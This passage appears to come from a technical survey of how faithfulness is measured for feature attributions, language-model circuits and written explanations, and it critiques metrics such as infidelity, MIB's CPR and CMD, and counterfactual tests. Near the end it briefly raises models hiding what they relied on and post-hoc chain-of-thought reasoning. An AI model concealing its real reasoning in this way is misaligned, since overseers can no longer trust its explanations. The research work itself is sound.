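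Bhatt and colleagues tested six methods on a network that predicts sepsis from hospital records. They used two set sizes and two kinds of replacement value, and a different method won each time:

| Set size | Replacement | Best method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | zero | DeepLIFT | 0.84 |
| 10 | training average | Shapley sampling | 0.58 |
| 20 | zero | integrated gradients | 0.68 |
| 20 | training average | gradient | 0.63 |

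With sets of 20 features, the plain gradient had the highest correlation of the six methods when features were replaced with their training average, and the lowest, 0.28, when they were replaced with zero. The choice of replacement therefore mattered at least as much as the set size. With zero replacement, DeepLIFT's correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.43 as the sets grew, although Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness rises with set size until the set contains all the informative features. The paper gives no margins of error and mentions only 17 input features, which is hard to reconcile with sets of 20. Its results are good evidence that the highest-scoring method can change, but they don't reliably show which method is best.

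### Infidelity

Correlation does not depend on the scale of the attributions. Doubling all of A's values leaves its correlation at 0.94 for *n* = 1, although its predictions are then much too large. Adding 0.1 to every value also leaves the correlation unchanged, even though the attribution then gives some importance to the useless token *d*.

Infidelity measures the size of the errors instead. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

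$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The term $I^{\top}\phi$ multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results, which gives the predicted change in output. The expression then subtracts the actual change, squares the difference and averages over many random changes. Lower is better. If a token counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed, the prediction is just the sum of the attributions of the removed tokens.

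Yeh and colleagues moved away from correlation for two reasons. They wanted to allow changes other than setting features to a fixed value, such as adding noise or blanking out random squares of an image. They also found squared error easier to minimise, and derived a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity.

The evaluator still has to choose the distribution of $I$, and that choice can include a set size. In the example, A has the lower infidelity when $I$ perturbs single tokens (0.026 against 0.058), but B has the lower infidelity when $I$ perturbs pairs (0.0625 against 0.0725).

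The best possible attribution also changes when tokens are removed in pairs. For single tokens, it is the list of individual falls, with an infidelity of zero. For pairs, the lowest infidelity comes from values of about 0.21, 0.26, 0.26 and −0.09. *b* and *c* tie for first place, and *d* has a negative value even though removing it never affects the output. The negative value offsets errors elsewhere, because no four numbers can match all six pairs.

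Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of $I$. Occlusion of single features is optimal when the evaluator removes one feature at a time, and the gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny changes to one feature. Shapley values are optimal when the evaluator draws sets of all sizes in particular proportions. In the example, the Shapley values are about 0.22, 0.27, 0.27 and 0. Using several sizes avoids choosing a single *n*, but the proportions then weight the sizes, as in an area score.

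These proofs also mean that the choice of $I$ can favour a method in advance. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from the image. The attribution they had optimised for squares had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP. When they switched to the changes for which SHAP is optimal, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Neither result is independent evidence that one method describes the model better.

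A test with a known answer provides somewhat better evidence. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the classifier had used. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and between 47 and 53% of the time with three others, which is about chance. But the random changes in this test removed exactly one half or the other, so the evaluators had already designed the score to test which half mattered. They would have had less reason to choose those changes if they hadn't known that the choice was between image and caption.

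### A stronger claim than a ranking

A ranking can be correct even if the attribution values behind it do not predict anything. Doubling all of A's values leaves its comprehensiveness unchanged at every *k* but raises its infidelity for single tokens from 0.026 to 0.216. If the user gets only a list of the most important words, the higher infidelity penalises the explanation for the size of values the user never sees. Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from comprehensiveness or from sufficiency.

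Infidelity is a fairer test for methods whose attribution values are meant to be amounts of the model's output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference. If a bank tells an applicant that low income took 0.2 off their score and a missed payment took off 0.1, the applicant can reasonably ask whether those amounts are right. But attention weights add up to 1 regardless of how confident the model is, so they weren't meant as amounts of probability.

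Even when attribution values predict effects, methods can use different units. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a simple model that predicts an investor's future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which correctly predict the return on each extra dollar. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000, which reverses the order. Both attributions are accurate, but adding up the gradients would not predict the effect of withdrawing the investments. Yeh and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of attribution separately, and multiply gradients by the difference between the input and a reference when they want contributions.

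Faithfulness correlation is less strict than infidelity because it ignores the overall scale of the attributions, but it still depends on more than their order. For example, the attributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and (0.90, 0.06, 0.04, 0) rank the four tokens identically, but their correlations at *n* = 2 are 0.56 and 0.20. Soft erasure uses the values differently, keeping half of a token's vector when its attribution is 0.5. Few attribution methods produce values with that meaning, so a poor soft score can come from the conversion into probabilities as well as from the explanation.

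## Circuits in language models: averaging over circuit size

Researchers who look for circuits score a model's internal parts instead of its input. They describe the network as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. An edge connects one node to a later node that takes its output as input. Researchers score the edges for a particular task, keep the highest-scoring ones and call the result a circuit. They therefore need a cutoff, just as evaluators of attributions do.

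A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually measure its performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

The most direct way to score an edge is to replace its signal with the signal from a different prompt, such as one with other names, and measure how much the logit difference changes. Testing every edge this way takes many model runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates each effect by multiplying the change in the signal by the gradient of the logit difference. EAP-IG makes the estimate more reliable by averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does for input features.

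The scores don't determine how many edges to keep. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Under this rule, the researcher's verdict cutoff (the level of faithfulness they consider sufficient) determines the selection cutoff (the number of edges kept).

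Another rule keeps everything whose estimated effect exceeds a fixed value. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used it to study how a small model processes sentences that are ambiguous at first. Their nodes were features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into more interpretable pieces. They kept features with an effect above 0.1 and edges with an effect above 0.001. On a faithfulness scale where 1 would match the full model, the same thresholds gave a circuit of 155 features that scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and a circuit of 65 features that scored 3.48 for another. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features, and Hanna and Mueller were annotating them by hand. They concede that they did not capture the full mechanism.

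### The faithfulness ratio

Those figures come from a ratio that most circuit studies now use in some form:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the performance measure, often the logit difference, and $G$ is the full model. To compute $m(C)$, the evaluator keeps the circuit $C$ and ablates everything else, replacing the signals outside $C$ with other values. For $m(\varnothing)$, the evaluator ablates the whole network. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 1.0 with everything ablated and 3.4 for the circuit, then $f$ is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8.

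The ratio has no fixed limits. It exceeds 1 when the circuit does better than the full model, as can happen when the circuit leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. It is negative when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports negative values instead of raising them to zero, because the sign is informative.

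Keeping only the circuit tests whether it is sufficient, so a high *f* doesn't show that the model needs the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs *f* with completeness, a score measured by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Like the rationale containing only "superb", a circuit with one of two interchangeable routes to the answer could have a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness above 0, because the model can still use the other route.

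The ratio also becomes erratic when its denominator is small. If the full model and the fully ablated one differ by only 0.01 on some prompt, a change of 0.1 in the circuit's logit difference moves *f* by 10. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. It reports that the ratio is unstable on general datasets as the number of edges varies, and proposes a different score.

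### CPR and CMD

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), computes *f* for circuits of many sizes and averages the results. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it can keep a share *k* of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|\,1 - f(C_k)\,\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of *f* against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. Both resemble the area scores for attributions, except that the evaluator varies how much of the network stays intact instead of how much of the input. MIB approximates the areas from ten circuit sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges.

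MIB has two scores because researchers want circuits for two purposes. CPR is for finding the components that help a model do a task well, so it rewards a circuit that outperforms the model. CMD is for judging how accurately a circuit accounts for what the model does. It penalises outperforming the model as much as an equal shortfall, because a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something that affects the model's output.

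A little algebra shows exactly when the two can disagree:

$$\text{CMD} = 1 - \text{CPR} + 2\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; f(C_k) - 1\big)\,dk$$

If no circuit outperforms the model at any size, the last term is zero and the two scores give the same information. Otherwise, an overshoot at one size can offset a shortfall at another in CPR but not in CMD. Suppose a method's circuits match the model at every size except 20% of the edges, where *f* is 0.5, and 50%, where it is 1.25. On MIB's grid, the two errors cancel exactly in CPR, so the method scores the same as a perfect one, while its CMD is 0.2 instead of zero. CMD is the better measure of faithfulness in the sense of an accurate account of the model.

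On GPT-2's IOI task, MIB reports a CMD of 0.75 for random circuits and 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG that computes its path at the model's input. Across the benchmark, methods that score edges by attribution and methods that train a mask to decide which edges to keep did better than most alternatives. The scores separate good methods from random selection by a wide margin, but they are less informative about whether a method finds good small circuits.

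### How little the small circuits count

MIB's ten sizes are close together at the small end and far apart at the large end, so they get very unequal weights when an evaluator measures the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines. The weights in this table are calculated from the ten sizes. The last column shows the weights if the evaluator plotted size on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10% is as large a step as going from 10 to 100%.

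| Share of edges kept | Weight under the trapezoidal rule | Weight on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 2% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 4% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 25% | 5.0% |

The trapezoidal rule gives 85% of the weight to circuit sizes of 20% or more and about 1.4% to sizes of 1% or less. (The second column sums to 99.9% because the area starts at 0.1%, not zero.) The full model alone gets a quarter of the weight, although *f* is 1 there for every method.

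With these weights, a circuit that recovers nothing until it includes every edge has a CMD of about 0.75, because its error is 1 at the first nine sizes and 0 at the last. This matches MIB's figure for random circuits on IOI. Other curves could give the same average, but a random half of GPT-2's edges plausibly recovers almost none of the model's performance on the task.

The weights also limit what a very good score can establish. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges or below and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034, which rounds to the 0.03 that MIB reports for EAP-IG-inputs. The reported CMD therefore can't rule out that EAP-IG-inputs fails at small sizes, though the method may not fail there. The score constrains *f* much more tightly for large circuits. With a CMD of 0.03, *f* can differ from 1 by at most 0.075 at half the edges and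 0.15 at a fifth of them.

The ranking of two methods can also depend on the scale. In an invented comparison, the "early" method recovers 90% of the model's performance at every size from 0.1 to 50% of the edges. The "late" method recovers nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% on. Most people who study circuits would prefer the early method, because it explains nearly all of the behaviour with a thousandth of the edges. But on the linear scale the late method scores slightly better on both CMD (0.074 against 0.075) and CPR (0.925 against 0.924). On the logarithmic scale the early method is much better, with a distance of 0.095 against 0.62.

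This result is awkward because researchers want small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* aims for a circuit that is much smaller than the model but still faithful and complete. A circuit with half of a model's edges is too large for anyone to read, so it hardly explains the model, yet that size influences CMD more than the eight smaller sizes combined.

The ordinary scale has some advantages. It gives each additional percentage point of edges the same weight, and it tests whether a ranking remains sensible well beyond the first few edges. It also avoids relying on tiny circuits, where adding a single edge may open or close a route through the network and make *f* jump. A logarithmic scale isn't neutral either, because its weights depend on where the grid starts. If the grid began at 1% instead of 0.1%, sizes of 20% and more would get 42% of the weight instead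 of 28%. As with area scores for attributions, publishing the whole curve would let readers choose their own weights.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, address circuit size more directly by testing whether a circuit contains edges it doesn't need. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure how much the circuit's performance changes. Repeating this shows how much performance typically changes when an unnecessary edge is removed. If removing one of the circuit's original edges changes performance no more than that, the edge is probably unnecessary too.

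They applied this and two other strict tests to six published circuits. The two circuits that programmers had written into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in Transformers, the IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the discovered circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The test of unnecessary edges doesn't average over sizes, so it needs no grid, but its verdict still depends on two cutoffs that the evaluator must choose, a quantile and a significance level.

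### Leaderboards and single sizes

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, describes a later community competition built on MIB, which ranked submissions by the benchmark's CMD and CPR scores on a private test set. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, presents entries that combine the edge scores of several other methods, for example by averaging them or taking the maximum. One of these entries had the strongest CPR, while a different team's submission had especially strong CMD.

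The other submission removed components whose effects on the output were inconsistent, and combined components that had positive effects with components that had large effects of either sign. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. They conclude that no method clearly won, because the best one seemed to depend on the score. This would be expected if the entrants' circuits sometimes outperformed the model, since the two scores can rank methods differently only in that case.

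Other work in 2026 still reports results at only one circuit size. *CircuitKIT* uses a single sparsity setting of 0.3 by default in its experiments. Rai and colleagues report faithfulness for the top 5% of edges, a size that has 4% of the weight in CMD. Their experiments also show a problem that could not be detected by measuring faithfulness at one size or averaging it over many.

They built datasets that mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit on each mixture. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits had these values of *f*:

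| Data used to find the circuit | *f* on addition | *f* on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks do badly on each other's task, which suggests that the model handles the two differently. The circuit from the mixture (last row) does well on both, but 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of the separate circuits, so it is closer to two mechanisms in one list of edges than to a single mechanism for addition and entity binding. A high *f* shows that the selected edges are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that they work together as one mechanism.

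Rai and colleagues also found this within single tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt had an *f* of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The gap would probably be smaller for larger circuits, because all circuits become more alike as they grow towards the full model. Evaluating circuits at a small fixed size can therefore reveal a difference that would look smaller in an average dominated by large circuits.

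### Checking against a known circuit

If researchers know which edges a model uses for a task, they can check a method's ranking without ablating anything in the evaluation. MIB does this with a model that has a known circuit, and reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every possible cutoff, the evaluator computes the share of the true circuit's edges that the method keeps and the share of all other edges that it keeps. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, counting ties as half. It is about 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

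AUROC doesn't require choosing a circuit size or use a ratio that could exceed 1. But when the true circuit is small, it too is largely insensitive to errors at the top of the ranking. Suppose a model has 10,000 edges, of which 100 belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 200 irrelevant edges first and then all 100 correct ones. Its AUROC is 1 − 200/9,900, or about 0.98, even though none of the top 100 edges belong to the circuit.

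Outside specially built models, the "known" circuit is usually one that earlier researchers found by hand. Overlap with it is weak evidence that a circuit is faithful, partly because a few missing nodes can break every route to the output. *PAHQ* (2025), which uses AUROC to evaluate a faster search method, cites findings that circuits sharing 90% of their nodes with a human-identified circuit can have a faithfulness as low as 0%. The paper therefore also reports a direct faithfulness score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that moderate overlap between circuits doesn't predict faithfulness.

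Even when a model's algorithm is completely known, the correct circuit can depend on how the evaluator ablates edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny model compiled from a program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One edge carries only information about position. Replacing its signal with the one from another string doesn't change the output, because the positions are the same in both strings. If the evaluator replaces the signal with zeros instead, the position information is lost and the model fails.

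The edge therefore belongs to the circuit when its signal is replaced with zero, but not when its signal is replaced with one from another input. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-replacement circuit as correct while testing search methods that replaced signals with those from other inputs, so the methods appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of replacement as the search methods, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

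### Ablation choices

Miller and colleagues also re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which an earlier team had found by hand for IOI. The earlier team reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. To measure this, they ablated whole nodes, replaced each signal with its average over similar prompts, and treated each position in the sentence separately. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed one or more of these choices at a time.

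Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower when the ablation used signals from individual prompts instead of averages, and when it covered every position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations of these choices scored the circuit above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best represented the original claim, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average.

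The score also depended on the order of two steps in the calculation. The original team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher result. On a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when a ratio's denominator is nearly zero. An average score close to 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

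Some of these variations are avoidable mistakes. Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who specifies a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of the selected components. This can make a circuit look better because its components can use connections that the search never selected.

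Replacing signals with averages from similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the information that the next word should be a name. The circuit then only has to identify the right name, whereas with zeros it must also determine that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so a circuit has no single faithfulness score until the researcher specifies the ablation. Every point on the curves behind CPR and CMD depends on this choice, and averaging over circuit size doesn't remove that dependence.

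### Misranked circuits of equal size

A change in scores would matter less if the better circuit always came out ahead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does, using pairs of circuits of the same size so that the selection cutoff could play no part. They started from a published circuit, swapped some of its edges for edges outside it, and repeated this to create a pool of candidates. For each candidate they measured two things:

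- Faithfulness, by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched those of the full model on 100 prompts. They computed this with three replacements: signals from other prompts (called resampling), averages and zeros.
- Behaviour, by how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 different prompts. They always used resampling here.

The table gives the share of candidate pairs misranked on four tasks. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better behaviour has the lower faithfulness score. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year, and the behaviour measure was whether the year was valid. In Docstring, the model completes the documentation of a computer program, and in Acronym, it predicts an acronym's letters.

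| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing the circuit that scored as more faithful under zero replacement worked no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the chosen circuit gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit.

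The contrast with 4.4% favours faithfulness under resampling, because the standard for behaviour also uses resampling. If zero replacement sets a harder task, as Miller and colleagues argue, some of the 53.4% may be circuits that are better at the harder task and worse at the easier one. The result is strong evidence that the two replacements favour different circuits, but weaker evidence that resampling picks the right one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

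Misranking was more common among circuits that automated methods had found. With resampling for both measures, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. But many of these pairs were nearly tied. The average loss in behaviour was between about 0.9 and 2 percentage points. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, one point is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Sampling error probably explains some of these reversals. It is less likely to explain those in the controlled pairs on the same four tasks, where 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

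Changing the faithfulness measure to the logit difference didn't solve the problem, as scores misranked 16.4% of the automatically discovered pairs on these tasks under resampling. This figure is directly relevant to *f* because, with the ablation and the task fixed, *f* only subtracts one constant from the logit difference and divides by another, so it normally ranks circuits of equal size in the same order as the logit difference does. CPR then averages *f* over circuit sizes, which can't correct an error that recurs at most sizes.

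Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The edges inside a circuit receive signals that depend on components outside it, so when the evaluator replaces those components, the circuit operates under conditions that never occur in the intact model. A circuit that tolerates these conditions can score higher than one that reproduces the model better.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the preference and did so again on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

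With so many attempts, some of the reversals may be luck, although the check on new prompts makes this less likely. The experiment supports context distortion as a cause in these pairs, but doesn't provide a better score. Restored signals can supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself, so an evaluator who restored enough of them would be testing the full model again.

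## Yes-or-no verdicts and continuous scores for written explanations

A written explanation rarely comes with a ranked list to cut, so selection cutoffs matter less here than they do for attributions and circuits. Most tests instead produce a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the explanation mentioned the decisive word, whether the answer changed, or whether the judge's score was high enough. A published rate of unfaithfulness is calculated from these verdicts, so it depends on where the evaluator draws the line between yes and no.

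### The counterfactual test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test. It has three steps:

1. Insert a word into the input and run the model again.
2. Check whether the model's answer changed.
3. If it did, check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

An explanation counts as unfaithful if it omits an added word that changed the model's answer. In one example from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model called the pair neutral. Changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" switched the model's answer to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

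This verdict can be wrong, because the new word may have made the model rely on another part of the input, and an explanation that names that part could be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare when words are inserted rather than deleted. They also warn that their rates don't estimate overall unfaithfulness, because the test covers only one way for an explanation to fail.

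The rates depend heavily on how the evaluator searches for words that flip the answer. Atanasova and colleagues used random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained an editor model to propose insertions. Both methods tried four candidates at each of four positions. The table gives the results for one of their models on e-SNLI:

| Insertions | Inputs with a flip | Share of those flips that the explanation omits | Unfaithful share of all inputs |
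|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.9% | 60.4% | 23.5% |
| Editor | 56.7% | 46.1% | 26.2% |
| Both combined | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |

The same model could therefore have an unfaithfulness rate of 23.5% or 60.4%, depending on the denominator. The model looks worse with random insertions than with the editor's insertions in the third column, but better in the last.

More attempts also raise the rate, because one unmentioned flip is enough to count an input as unfaithful. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of producing one, 16 attempts would flag 28% of inputs and 32 would flag 48%. Real attempts on the same sentence aren't independent, but Atanasova and colleagues note that a larger search could find more unfaithful explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same test with 20 insertions per input, all written by a GPT model,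 so its rates come from a different search.

A model can also pass the test without explaining anything. If its explanations always repeat the whole input, they always mention the inserted word, so the unfaithfulness rate is zero.

### Correlating mentions with the size of the shift

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identify this loophole and also object that the flip rule can count a tiny shift in probability and miss a large one. In one of their e-SNLI examples, a sentence about napping children is paired with the claim that children are playing childish games. Inserting "gloriously" before "playing" left the model's answer at contradiction but shifted 21 percentage points of probability between the possible answers. The explanation mentioned "gloriously", but the counterfactual test doesn't count this case because the answer didn't change.

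Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test or CCT, measures each shift with the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the insertion:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 if no probability changes and 1 if all of it moves to answers that had none. The score is then the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Because a mention is either 0 or 1, the correlation can be written as

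$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\overline{\text{TVD}}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\text{TVD}}_{\text{omitted}}}{\text{SD}(\text{TVD})}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of insertions that the explanations mention and SD is the standard deviation. A score of 0 means that mentions carry no information about which words had an effect, at least in the linear sense that a correlation measures.

An invented example with two possible answers shows how far the two tests can diverge. Models X and Y respond to four insertions with the same probabilities but mention different words:

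| Insertion | Probability of the original answer | TVD | Flip | X mentions it | Y mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 to 0.51 | 0.48 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.02 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 to 0.10 | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.90 to 0.89 | 0.01 | no | no | no |

X omits one of the two words that flipped the answer, so its unfaithfulness rate is 50%, while Y's is zero. But X mentions exactly the two words with large effects, and its CCT is 0.93, compared with 0.27 for Y. A model that mentioned all four words would also have an unfaithfulness rate of zero, but its CCT would be undefined because a correlation can't be calculated when the mentions don't vary.

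The CCT still treats each mention as yes or no, so a passing reference to a word counts as much as naming it as the main reason. Siegel and colleagues point out that the score is highest when explanations mention exactly those words whose effect exceeds some value. In the example, no pattern of mentions scores higher than X's, so the highest-scoring explanations apply a cutoff between 0.02 and 0.48. The evaluator no longer chooses this cutoff, which now depends on the mix of insertions.

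Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on e-SNLI and two common-sense tasks: ECQA, which has multiple-choice questions, and ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that defies common sense. These are the results for the largest model when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Unfaithfulness under the original test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
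| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result under the original test and the worst under the CCT. Its explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention words that changed the answer and words that didn't at similar rates. The low CCT score is more informative because a reader couldn't use those explanations to tell which words mattered.

Both tests still compare only the model's inputs and outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanation matches its internal workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if an insertion changes the answer probabilities, the evaluator has learned something about what the model depends on and can check the explanation against it. This check can catch some unfaithful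 explanations, but it can't prove that an explanation is faithful.

### How much the probabilities add

The same group later tested whether the probabilities were necessary. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared the CCT on 75 models with a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which correlates mentions with flips. This change would reverse the result in the invented example, with X scoring 0 and Y scoring 1. On real models it made little difference. Across combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for only 9%.

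Most of the CCT's advantage over the original test therefore comes from also counting mentions of words that had no effect. Replacing the flip rule with a continuous measure adds little because most randomly inserted words barely change the probabilities, so cases like insertion 1 are uncommon. They are even rarer when a model explains before it answers, because it tends to be more confident after writing its explanation. Insertions designed to cause moderate shifts could make the probabilities matter more.

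Both correlational scores have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how often insertions flip the answer. Let $H$ be the share of answer-flipping words that the explanations mention, $F$ the share of other words that they mention, and $k$ the number of flips divided by the number of non-flips. Then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(H-F)}{\sqrt{(kH+F)\,\big(k(1-H)+(1-F)\big)}}$$

Two invented styles of explanation show the effect:

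| Style | $H$ | $F$ | Score if half of insertions flip the answer | Score if about 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Short | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Long explanations score higher than short ones when inserted words often change the model's answer, but lower when such flips are rare, even though neither style has changed. When nearly all insertions are harmless, explanations that mention even a small share of them produce many irrelevant mentions. Flips are rare in practice. Siegel and colleagues report the rate for one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, whose answer changed after only 1.4% of insertions on ComVE. Asking that model for concise explanations raised its score under both the CCT and the phi-CCT.

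To compute their alternative, F-AUROC, the evaluator asks each model for explanations at several levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, plots $H$ against $F$ for each level, and takes the area under the outer boundary of the points. A model that could produce both invented styles on request would score 0.83, however rare flips were. Mentions that carry no information score 0.5, the minimum.

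F-AUROC averages over how readily explanations mention things, but it still uses the flip rule to decide which words mattered. This makes only one side of the comparison threshold-free. The flip rule doesn't require answer probabilities, so evaluators can use F-AUROC to test proprietary models whose probabilities aren't available.

All of these scores rose with a model's accuracy, F-AUROC most strongly. Siegel and colleagues suggest that this may reflect less noise in the measure. Another possibility is that accurate models tend to change their answers for sensible reasons on common-sense tasks, so an explanation that merely sounds plausible will mention the right words. Siegel and colleagues note that an accurate model probably faces little conflict between plausibility and faithfulness on such tasks. The trend is therefore weak evidence about tasks where a model has a reason to hide what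 it relied on.

### Truncating a chain of thought

Evaluators can also alter the explanation itself if the model writes it before answering. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer without most of the reasoning, they call the reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

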